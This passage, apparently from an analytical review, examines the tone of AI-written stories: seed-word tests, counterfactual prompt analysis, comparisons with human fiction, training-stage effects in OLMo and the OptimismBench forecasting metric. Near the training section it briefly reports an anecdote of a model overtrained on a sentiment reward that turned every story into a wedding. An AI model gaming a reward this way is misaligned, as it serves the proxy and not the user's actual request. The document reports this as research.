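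In a made-up example, GPT-4o's stories average 4.5 on the "information" lists and 4.0 on the "health" lists, while Qwen2's average 3.6 and 3.9. GPT-4o's gap is 0.5 and Qwen2's is −0.3, so the gaps differ by 0.8. If story scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each average covers 100 stories, the standard error of that difference is 0.4, so the result would only just stand out from chance. Reliably finding an effect half that size would take well over 400 stories per average. The effect may well be small, because words that two models label differently are likely to be mild.

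Random labels would make the link look weaker still. If both models label a word at random, with equal odds of tragedy and comedy, there is a 1 in 16 chance that GPT-4o puts it under tragedy twice and Qwen2 puts it under comedy twice. The word would then look like a firm disagreement even though the labels were random. With ten runs per model instead of two, the chance of such a consistent split falls to about one in a million. Labeling the words many more times before building the lists would therefore make sense.

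Researchers could run an easier check without new stories by counting, for each of GPT-4o's 600 stories, how many of the five seed words *Llama* had put under tragedy. If Llama's labels predict the tone of GPT-4o's stories about as well as GPT-4o's own labels do, the labels mostly reflect word associations that models share. If GPT-4o's own labels predict it clearly better, that would be the first real evidence in the CSI data of something particular to GPT-4o.

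Human ratings of the words provide another baseline. Psychologists have collected valence ratings for thousands of English words, and researchers could average the ratings of the five seed words in each list. They could then calculate the correlation that remains between the labels and the story scores once human ratings are taken into account. This is called a partial correlation:

partial *r* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) / √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

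Here *r*₁ is the correlation between a model's labels and the story scores, *r*₂ is the correlation between human ratings of the words' unpleasantness and the story scores, and *r*₃ is the correlation between the labels and the human ratings. If these were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.8, the partial correlation would be only 0.06. The labels would predict the story scores to some extent on their own, but would add almost nothing to what the human ratings already predicted.

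All these designs also need a judge that is not one of the models being tested. If Qwen2 is the judge, the swapped lists could show a model-by-word effect even if Qwen2's writing had none.

### Finding the words responsible

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, directly test the influence of each part of a prompt. They look for the smallest pieces that cause a model's output to have some property, such as negative sentiment. In a simple example, they ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored each story's sentiment. The scores varied widely but were negative on average. When they removed "horrible", the average rose above zero, so the word counts as an explanation for the negative sentiment.

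The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt several times and average the scores. Continue only if the average passes a chosen threshold, such as being negative overall.
2. Hide one piece of the prompt behind underscores, run the new prompt the same number of times and average again. Repeat this for every piece.
3. Record any single piece whose removal brings the average back across the threshold.
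4. Try combinations of the remaining pieces, starting with the smallest, and discard any combination that contains an explanation already found.

Applying this to the CSI story task would mean generating more than one story per list.

Goethals and colleagues applied the method to longer story prompts, hiding whole sentences. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, and scored ten outputs per prompt with VADER. Explanations averaged just over two sentences. One prompt included a mock argument about the right to own a dog, and both models continued it very negatively, with scores of 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1. Hiding the same two sentences, which called infringement and coercion "immoral", brought both scores to zero. This looks like a word effect, since both models reacted to the same text. However, the scores near 1 may exaggerate how dark the continuations were, because VADER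 often gives long texts overly extreme scores.

The result was different when the models wrote articles from a news headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. A classifier labelled 8 out of 10 articles from each model as right-leaning. Hiding "RFK" reduced this to 3 out of 10 for Llama, and hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0 for OLMo. Different words apparently led to the same rate in the two models, which is consistent with a word's effect depending on the model.

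However, OLMo's rate also fell to 1 out of 10 when the hidden word was "to", which has no obvious right-leaning connotation. The underscores may have made the headline look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which would change the output whichever word they covered. Replacing a word with a neutral one would be a safer way to test a story prompt, and the researchers note that the method allows this.

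Goethals and colleagues also paraphrased the sentences that the method had identified. With OLMo, this reduced the story prompts' average negative sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. That gap of 0.03 is very small compared with the scores' standard deviations of about 0.35. In nearly a third of cases, the random sentence also appeared in an explanation, which would have narrowed the gap. But most of the reduction came from paraphrasing anything at all. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that chatbots' generally positive tone may have made the sentences more cheerful.

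For GPT-4o's ghost story, researchers could replace each of the five seed words in turn with a neutral word and generate ten stories per version, plus ten from the original list, for a total of 60. If the average tragedy score fell sharply without "tears" but hardly changed without "adult", then "adult" added little to the tragedy despite being labeled a tragic seed word. Testing every combination of the five words would take 32 versions, or 320 stories, but it would show how the words affect each other. For example, "spirits" suggests ghosts next to "tears" but could just as well mean drinks next to "festival".

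Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to explaining a system's default behaviour. If a model writes gloomy stories whatever the prompt, hiding words won't change the result and the search will find no explanation. They add that finding none would be informative, because it would suggest that the cause lies in the system. In the dog example, GPT-2 still wrote quite a few negative stories after the researchers removed "horrible". The remaining words give little reason for a sad story, so those stories would be a better place than the original ones to look for GPT-2's own tendencies.

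Prompts can also set up a situation without using emotional words. *A Keyword-Free Clinical Stimulus Battery for Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion* provides 192 short scenes that evoke one of eight emotions through events alone. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and length. The collection was built for studying how models represent emotion internally, but researchers could also ask several models to continue the neutral scenes and compare the average tone. All the models would then start from the same prompts, none of which would contain a word like "tears".

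### The best case for the CSI

Ma and colleagues can fairly claim that the labels carry over from one task to another. In all six models, the tone of stories written later from the same words followed the labels. Some of the labels look arbitrary. GPT-4o, for example, labelled "they" and "They" differently. But if the labels had depended mainly on capital letters or on neighbouring words in the batch, we would have little reason to expect the later stories to match them.

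A model's test results don't always match its writing. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues compared eight open models' answers to questionnaires about personality and values with profiles based on text the models generate. They concluded that the questionnaires give a misleading picture. A test whose results do match a model's writing therefore has an advantage, even if most of the match comes from the ordinary meanings of words.

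The link may also be stronger than the published labels suggest. If roughly half of GPT-4o's words have firm labels, nearly half of the words in its tragic group got there by chance. A list of five "tragic" words would then contain, on average, fewer than three that GPT-4o consistently labels that way, and the rest would weaken the effect. If the labels work as Ma and colleagues believe, labelling each word ten times and keeping only those with stable labels should increase the difference in tone between comic and tragic lists.

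## The usual tone of model-written fiction and the effect of training

The CSI stories can't show what tone a model would choose without seed words. Other researchers have given models less guidance, such as a genre, an opening situation or just a request for a story, and compared the results with human writing. Most found that things turn out well more often in models' stories than in people's. But when Li and colleagues followed one model through its training, neutral narration increased the most. The finished model wrote slightly fewer warm sentences than the human authors it was imitating.

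### Plots and endings

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films in English. GPT-4 then wrote a matching synopsis for each from the film's genre, a reworded title and a reworded opening situation. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the synopses by how the main character's fortunes changed over the story, with three people reading each synopsis.

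| Shape of the plot | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then another fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots were "Man in Hole" stories, with a fall and then a recovery. This was also the most common shape among the human plots, but GPT-4 used it more often. Assuming about half of the 440 synopses were GPT-4's, only three of them showed a steady fall, compared with about 30 of the human ones. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

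Tian and colleagues also tracked the main character's feelings. They had GPT-4 describe those feelings in each sentence with three adjectives, such as "anxious" or "relaxed", and used a lexicon to score each adjective's valence, or pleasantness. The feelings were less pleasant in the human-written plots than in GPT-4's, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. GPT-4 was judging its own work, but the human annotators' results are consistent with this finding.

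This evidence covers only one model from 2023, and it comes from summaries, which leave out much of what gives fiction its mood. It also seems to reflect a default that prompts can change, since plot diversity rose by 45 per cent when the researchers built story arcs into the prompts.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, studied how characters get along. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write about 250 science fiction stories, and compared these with 168 human-written stories from Project Gutenberg. A program split each story into about a hundred pieces and linked any two characters who appeared in the same piece. A sentiment classifier scored each piece. A link counted as +1 if the pieces the pair shared were positive on balance, and −1 if they were negative.

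The average tie was −0.06 in the human stories, while the models' averages ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o mini to 0.66 for GPT-4o. This means that about 83 per cent of GPT-4o's ties were positive, compared with 47 per cent in the human stories. All four models used the same prompt template, so these averages compare the tone of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini more fairly than the published CSI results compare any two models.

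A positive tie doesn't have to mean friendship, since two enemies who keep meeting at cheerful banquets would have one. The human baseline is also questionable. Project Gutenberg mostly holds books that are out of copyright, and older science fiction may contain more danger. Nonaka and Perry also dropped 87 of the 255 human stories for having too few characters or ties.

In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined main characters. They had a Llama model work out a writing prompt that could have produced each of 200 recent Reddit stories. Eight models, most of them small, then wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. A language model classified every main character on eight qualities, including whether the character changes and whether the ending settles the character's fate.

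In most of the models' stories, the main character reached a clear resolution, while most of the human writers' stories left something open. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story. Larger models gave nearly the same results as smaller ones.

A story can resolve clearly and still end sadly, so the tendency towards closure isn't direct evidence of happy endings. Brei and colleagues conjecture that the characters often go from sad to joyful. The tendency towards closure is also inconsistent. When models wrote several stories from the same prompt, only 3 per cent of the prompts produced the same result for closure every time.

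### Taking turns with a person

A model that writes with a person has to respond to that person's mood. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) analysed 87 stories, each written by a person and a model together. The person began, and each partner wrote ten turns of about 25 to 30 words. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. The study scored the valence of every turn with the method of Lyngbaek and colleagues.

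Model turns averaged 0.004 for pleasantness and human turns −0.089. The difference is statistically clear but small, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of the turns. The models also followed the person's mood. When a human turn was one point more pleasant, the model's next turn was on average 0.23 points more pleasant. People followed the models much less, with a matching rise of about 0.09 points.

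If a person writes a gloomy turn at −0.5, these figures give an expected model reply of about −0.09, which is darker than the model's average but far brighter than the person's turn. Most of that brightening occurs because neither partner follows the other very closely. A person answering a model's turn at −0.5 would also be expected to write something brighter, at about −0.13.

The follow-up study by Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, added 36 stories by pairs of people and 80 by pairs of identical models, written with the same instructions. The researchers measured the gap between the two partners' average valence in each story, on a different scale from the first study. The gap averaged 0.060 when a person wrote with a model, 0.041 for two people and 0.028 for two copies of a model. Any two writers will differ somewhat by chance, but the larger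 gap in mixed pairs suggests that people and models have different usual tones. The measure does not show which partner was more positive.

The positive tone also appears in very short texts. *Making Sense of "Cozy Chaos"* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu) compared 24 models with 24 students on wordplay tasks, such as finishing the phrase "a sea of". Students wrote things like "broken hearts", while one model answered "endless serenity". Twelve of the 15 most positive sets of answers came from models, and 12 of the 15 most negative came from students. The students often used irony, which a sentiment classifier may well score as negative, and none were native English speakers.

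### Models from 2026

Few studies seem to have measured the tone of stories by models released in 2026. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) come close in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They asked GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small OLMo model to write or tell a story, with almost no other instructions. They used five slightly different wordings and collected 20,000 stories. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

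Hamilton and Mimno note that the characters' jobs, such as clockmaker, baker and innkeeper, suggest an idyllic preindustrial world. That setting fits a gentle tone, but a story set there can still be tragic, and Hamilton and Mimno did not score the stories for sentiment.

Such repetition makes it harder to measure a model's default tone by simply asking for a story. A thousand stories may be a few plots repeated many times, and their average score could then depend largely on how those plots usually turn out. Random seed words, as in the CSI, push a model towards more varied material.

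Other ways of adding variety seem less effective. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that larger models and models with more post-training converge on generic narratives. Each story resembles an individual human story more closely, but the stories as a group lack the variety of human ones. Showing a model all of its previous stories reduced repetition but did little to increase overall diversity.

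### One model at four stages of training

To see how training affects tone, Li and colleagues used versions of OLMo with 32 billion parameters from four stages of training:

1. the base model
2. the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers
3. the model after preference optimisation
4. the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check

Each version continued the same human-written stories: 3,023 published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 written by recruited writers in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut every story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences, and each version wrote five continuations from each cut. They used their fiction classifier to compare these with what the human author had written next.

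For *The New Yorker*, the percentages of sentences with each kind of label were as follows.

| Emotion | Human | Base | Example answers | Preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
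| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other emotions | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model wrote more than twice as many conflict sentences as the human authors, and the final model wrote fewer than half as many. Most of that drop came during training on the example answers. Preference training then roughly halved surprise and curiosity. Sadness and warmth changed little after the example-answer stage, and reinforcement learning barely affected any of the emotions.

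The post-trained versions had explicit instructions to keep the tone, style and narrative voice of the story so far, so a model that continues a heated story in flat narration is not following these instructions. The human-written opening also gives the model a mood to copy, so Li and colleagues expect that the flattening could be greater when a model writes a whole story by itself.

The base model's figures are less reliable. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 500 words in 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. A longer sentence is more likely to contain something emotional, but the classifier still gives it a single label.

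The base model also received only the beginning of the story, without instructions. In a separate test, the researchers gave it the instructions as plain text, and the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79 to 69 per cent. This drop is about a quarter of the drop between the base model and the next version, so some of the apparent effect of training comes from the prompt.

The base model's excess of conflict appeared only in its continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*. In its continuations of the workshop stories, 12.2 per cent of sentences showed conflict, close to the human writers' 11.2 per cent. The figures for StoryStar were 9.7 and 9.9 per cent.

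Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and finished versions of three other models. In every case, the finished version had a smaller share of conflict and surprise than its base model, but not all the finished versions were below the human level. Each cell below gives the human percentage first, then the finished model's. The human figures vary slightly because the sets of matched stories differ.

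| Model | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0, 20.7 | 26.5, 19.5 | 23.2, 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0, 38.9 | 25.4, 29.1 | 22.6, 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2, 35.3 | 25.4, 55.9 | 22.6, 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1, 32.8 | 25.4, 27.9 | 22.6, 24.9 |

Only OLMo finished far below the human authors. The other three models came close to them on *The New Yorker* and exceeded them on the other two sources, with Llama at more than twice the human level. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that post-training reduces conflict and surprise, but the evidence that it leaves models' stories flatter than people's comes mainly from OLMo.

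### How a story can be both happier and more neutral

Model-written fiction can have both happier plots and more neutral sentences, because the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues had annotators judge the course of a character's fortunes, while Li and colleagues counted emotional sentences wherever they occurred in a continuation.

In an invented example, a person and a model each write a story of 20 sentences. Unpleasant sentences score −1, neutral ones 0 and pleasant ones 1.

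| | Human story | Model story |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant sentences | 9 | 4 |
| Neutral sentences | 6 | 12 |
| Pleasant sentences | 5 | 4 |
| Average score | −0.2 | 0 |
| Last five sentences | 4 unpleasant, 1 neutral | 3 pleasant, 2 neutral |
| Average score of the ending | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The model's story has twice as many neutral sentences as the human story and fewer pleasant ones, but its ending is much happier. Its average sentiment is also higher because it has fewer unpleasant sentences.

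OLMo's *New Yorker* results follow a similar pattern, with the final model's continuations less unpleasant than the human text but no warmer. Sentences of conflict, fear or sadness, counted here as unpleasant, made up 36.6 per cent of the human text and 28.9 per cent of the final model's. Warm sentences fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.6 per cent. The drop in unpleasant sentences came entirely from conflict, since fear and sadness both rose.

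In the last tenth of each story, 45 per cent of the final OLMo model's sentences were neutral, compared with 28 per cent of the human authors'. The model's figure was almost the same when it wrote the last 60 per cent of a story, so its endings were about as restrained as the rest of its writing.

A restrained ending can still be happy. In one workshop story, a painter wakes after a night in which a painted room seemed to become real. The final model continued, "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed." The painter's situation has improved, but the sentence expresses little emotion. Li and colleagues chose this story as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

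This explanation is an inference, because the two studies used different models and different writing tasks. Annotators could test it directly by judging the plots of OLMo's continuations from all four stages. If happy endings became more common while warm sentences did not, both findings would hold for the same stories.

### Which human writers?

The gap between models and people depends heavily on which human writers are used for comparison. The table compares the final version of OLMo with each group of human writers, again with the human percentage first.

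| Human stories | Neutral sentences | Conflict sentences |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 28.7, 45.1 | 20.0, 7.7 |
| Workshop stories | 36.2, 40.2 | 11.2, 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 38.6, 38.8 | 9.9, 5.2 |

OLMo's fiction has 16 percentage points more neutral narration than *The New Yorker*'s, but differs from StoryStar's by only 0.2 points. With just 100 StoryStar stories, the true human figure could easily be three points higher or lower, but even then the gap would be far smaller than the one for *The New Yorker*. OLMo's writing varied less between the sources than the human writing did.

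The shortage of conflict is more robust. OLMo wrote at most about half as many conflict sentences as the human authors, whichever group it continued. With StoryStar, though, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell by about six percentage points, and the share of other emotions, rather than the share of neutral sentences, rose by about the same amount. Those other emotions include joy, love, fear and grief, so the total doesn't show whether the stories became happier.

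One objection is that post-training may cut melodrama, as a good editor would. Li and colleagues answer that OLMo's writing differs most from the fiction in *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited. Their reply is reasonable, although one magazine is a narrow standard for good editing.

The results of the other studies also depend on which human writers they used. Tian and colleagues compared GPT-4 with filmmakers, Brei and colleagues used amateurs on Reddit, and the human pairs in the co-writing research were university students. Any one of these groups could be unusually gloomy, but it's less likely that all of them were. The general finding that models write more positively than people is therefore easier to believe than the size of the gap in any single study.

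### Where the tone might come from

Researchers seldom train models specifically to write stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveyed work that draws on theories of narrative and found that story generation relied almost entirely on prompting. A model's habits in fiction may therefore be mostly side effects of training for other purposes.

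Preference data is one plausible source. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3 for 11 words that were unusually common in the generated stories, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". "Elias" appeared about 3 times per million words in contemporary novels, 53 times in the fiction used for post-training, and 2,428 times in the generated stories.

Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage of training, from 3.0 per cent of the stories in the example answers to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of stories can disproportionately influence what a model writes.

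Tone might spread in the same way. If the preferred answers include even a modest number of calm stories, a model could learn to write calmly in general. This would fit the drop in surprise and curiosity after OLMo's preference training. Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that training teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters. A model that learns to avoid violent or sexual material could easily end up writing stories with less conflict.

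The evidence is indirect, however. The study traced names, jobs and places, but didn't retrain a model without the lighthouse stories. The example answers also contained about two-thirds of the stories with the 11 words, so the case against the later stages depends on how concentrated the words were rather than how many stories there were.

Readers' tastes could strengthen the effect. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers rated a model's story more enjoyable than a human one in 67 per cent of ratings. Reward models, which developers train to predict which text people will prefer, may add a bias of their own. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing reward models on pairs of stories in which one was known to be better. The reward models picked the better story much less often when a person had written it and a model had written the other than when models had written both. Training with these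 reward models could reinforce whatever tone language models already have. Neither result shows that readers or reward models favour happy endings in particular.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may also have made OLMo's fiction flatter, since it lost most of its conflict at that stage. Li and colleagues suggest that the style of task-oriented prose may carry over into fiction. The stories in the training data are an unlikely cause, because Hamilton and Mimno found plenty of fan fiction, crude humour and adult content among them. If the example answers did flatten OLMo's fiction, the explanations and advice probably contributed more than the stories. The drop in conflict was much smaller outside *The New Yorker*. On StoryStar, the share of conflict sentences fell only from 9.7 to 8.4 per cent.

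Developers could also reward positive text directly, deliberately or by accident. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, the pseudonymous writer janus relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally overtrained a model to produce text with positive sentiment, and its stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. At least once, the model finished a story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

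The anecdote is second-hand, but it's a believable account of what happens when a reward depends on little besides sentiment. Tian and colleagues suggest that a milder version of this effect may explain GPT-4's happy plots, because training on human feedback pushes models towards a positive, helpful manner, but they did not test this. OLMo's results give little support to that explanation. A reward for positive text should have increased warmth, yet OLMo's final version wrote no more warm sentences than the human writers in the *New Yorker* did.

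Some of the gap may reflect a lack of skill. When Tian and colleagues asked people and models to find the turning points in a plot, people located the major setback 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4 23 per cent. In its own plots, GPT-4 placed the setback and the climax too early compared with human writers, and the researchers noticed that it often resolved them quickly. A model that handles setbacks poorly will write milder stories whether or not its training favoured happy ones. Newer models are probably better at this, so if skill is the main cause, the gap should be shrinking.

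An experiment with OLMo could help separate these explanations. Researchers could take the version trained on example answers and run preference training on two copies of it, one with the original pairs of answers and the other with pairs in which the preferred story ends badly as often as the rejected one. If only the first copy then wrote more happy endings, the preference data would be responsible. If both did, something else would have to be the cause.

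## Whether a story's tone reveals a disposition of the model

Knowing which stage of training gave a model's stories their tone wouldn't settle what the tone is evidence of. GPT-4o's story about weeping ghosts, whose seed words included "tears" and "spirits", could be dark for at least four reasons:

- The words themselves tend to appear in sad or eerie text.
- GPT-4o settled on a ghost story, and ghost stories are usually gloomy.
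- The list looks like a request for something dark, and GPT-4o was good at meeting the request.
- GPT-4o treats bad outcomes as likely, so a plot that could go either way tends to go badly.

A gloomy story could result from the words in the prompt, the genre, the model's attempt to satisfy a perceived hint, or an expectation that things will turn out badly. Only the last resembles pessimism in people. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by changing the task. Replacing "tears" with "kettle" should lighten the story if the words are responsible, and asking for a realistic story set in an office should lighten it if the genre is responsible. Telling the model that a computer drew the words at random should lighten it if the model was trying to satisfy a hint. If the stories stay gloomy after all these changes, that would be better evidence of an expectation, especially if the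 model also gives gloomy forecasts outside fiction.

### Authors and their stories

A tragic story is poor evidence of a human author's outlook. A crime novelist can write about murder in every book and still be optimistic about their own future. Language models give even more reason for caution, because they learned from the work of a vast number of authors and can write in almost any mood on request.

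There may also be more than one layer of fiction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, suggest thinking of the assistant that users talk to as a character written by the model. On that view, Cassandra in the ghost story is a character invented by another character, so her fate is two steps removed from anything the model might expect about the world.

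On the other hand, a stable habit matters to users whatever causes it. If a teacher has a chatbot write 200 bedtime stories and 190 end in a rescue, the children hear 190 rescues, whether or not the model has any expectation about rescues. The comparison with novelists is also imperfect. We can learn about a novelist's outlook from how they live, but nearly all the evidence about a chatbot comes from the text it produces, including its stories, advice and forecasts.

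A model could have a disposition to end stories happily when the prompt doesn't mention a mood, in the same sense that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Having such a disposition doesn't require the model to expect anything. Calling the model optimistic is a further claim, which needs evidence from outside fiction.

### Disposition as repeatable choice

*Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the modest sense, defining a disposition as a stable regularity in one model's output when researchers repeat the same task under controlled conditions. In this task, the model plans a story but does not write it. It reads 200 constraints, each describing a possible feature of a story, then picks 20 as the most useful and justifies each choice.

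*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the constraints. It provides 50 each for events, style, characters and setting, all of similar length and grammatical form. It has models choose constraints rather than write stories because a finished story reflects ability as well as preference, whereas a model that writes tragedies badly can still choose a tragic plot.

Six models from 2025 did the task under three instructions: a basic one, one that stressed quality and one that stressed creativity. Each model repeated the task 160 times per instruction, with the constraints in a new random order and no memory of earlier runs. The researchers then compared every pair of runs using Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of choices *A* and *B* is

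J = (number of constraints in both *A* and *B*) / (number in *A*, *B* or both)

Two runs that share 10 of their 20 choices contain 30 different constraints between them, so *J* is 10/30, or 0.33. If the choices were random, two runs would share two constraints on average, for a *J* of about 0.05. The table gives the results for the basic instruction, with the approximate number of shared choices calculated from *J*.

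| Model | Jaccard similarity | Choices shared by two runs | Constraints ever chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 9 | 123 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 7 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 7 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.19 | 6 | 196 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | 5 | 200 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.08 | 3 | 200 |

GPT-5 has a marked disposition by this definition, while Qwen-Max does only a little better than random choice. The models usually differed more from one another than a single model did across different instructions.

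Jung and colleagues also report a diversity score, the effective number of constraints. If *p*ₖ is the share of all choices that went to constraint *k*, the score is 1/Σ*p*ₖ². A model that always made the same 20 choices would score 20, and one that spread its choices evenly would score 200. GPT-5 scored 43 and Qwen-Max 130. The diversity score adds little to the similarity score, because with 20 choices per run, two runs share an average of about 400 divided by the effective number, which for GPT-5 is 400/43, or roughly 9.

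Neither score shows whether the choices are hopeful or bleak. In an extra experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to choose constraints as "a hopeful writer who believes in human resilience and positive change" and as a cynical writer who exposes futility and failure. Jaccard similarity was 0.34 with the optimistic instruction and 0.32 with the pessimistic one, and the model used 109 different constraints in one case and 110 in the other. But the choices shifted sharply on the researchers' map of how often each constraint was chosen.

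Consistency therefore doesn't show whether a model leans optimistic or pessimistic, so a test of optimism has to look at what the model chose. It would be useful to measure how many choices an optimistic run shares with a pessimistic one. If runs with the same instruction share about ten choices, for example, and runs with opposite instructions share only four, the instruction clearly matters. The experiment also shows that a short instruction can redirect the choices, so any claim about a model's disposition should include the instruction under which it holds.

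Most of the choices models made in *Style over Story* have little to do with how a story turns out. They picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, and only about four in every 20 choices were events. A study of optimism would do better to offer only events, with a good and a bad outcome for each. It would also need to have the models write the stories, since Jung and colleagues claim only that their task measures selection.

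### Asking for odds instead of stories

If a model's dark stories reflect an expectation, the expectation should also affect its forecasts. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health. They asked for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the corresponding bad outcome, such as not passing it. With *s*⁺ as the first answer and *s*⁻ as the second, both out of 100, the score for a scenario is

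Skew = *s*⁺ − (100 − *s*⁻)

Suppose a model gives a student a 60 per cent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 50 per cent chance of passing, so Skew is 60 − 50, or +10. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

Fourteen of the 16 models scored as optimistic. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Selected scores follow.

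| Model | Average Skew |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

The scores are stable. In checks on a few of the models, the sign of the score stayed the same when the researchers changed the system prompt, the temperature or whether the scenario was about "you" or "a person". In a comparison of six languages, the standard deviation of scores was 7.2 points between models, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. But when a scenario stated the true odds, every model reproduced them and the bias disappeared.

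It is more doubtful that Skew measures optimism. Its formula is equivalent to *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ − 100, so the score rises when a model rates success as more likely, but also when it rates *failure* as more likely. Four imaginary forecasters illustrate the problem.

| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Label under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | No bias |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | No bias |
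| 50 | 70 | +20 | Optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |

The last row uses Cho and Koshiyama's startup example. Most people would call a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure fairly optimistic, but the formula labels this forecast pessimistic. A forecaster who always expected the best and whose two answers added up to 100 would score zero.

Skew seems closer to measuring whether a model gives a high estimate for whatever the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes 57.3 per cent on average and bad outcomes 55.8 per cent, and Cho and Koshiyama attribute its score to inflating both answers rather than to optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4 and 48.9 per cent, so its low score came mainly from its estimates of success.

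A fairer comparison would average the chance of success implied by the two answers:

implied success = (*s*⁺ + 100 − *s*⁻) / 2

This gives about 50.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is still gloomier, but by 3.5 points, compared with 20.8 on Skew. The scenarios have no known true odds, so this number can't show which model is right, but it at least rises when a model becomes more hopeful.

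The same problem helps explain an odd result from a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. When models rated how significant the opportunities and risks were, Skew was between +16 and +42. When they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, it was between −13 and −69 for six of the seven. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that no single tilt affects every task. Given the formula, the models may have rated both opportunities and risks as important and recommended neither course strongly, which is compatible with any outlook.

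### Opposite shifts from training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared base models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |

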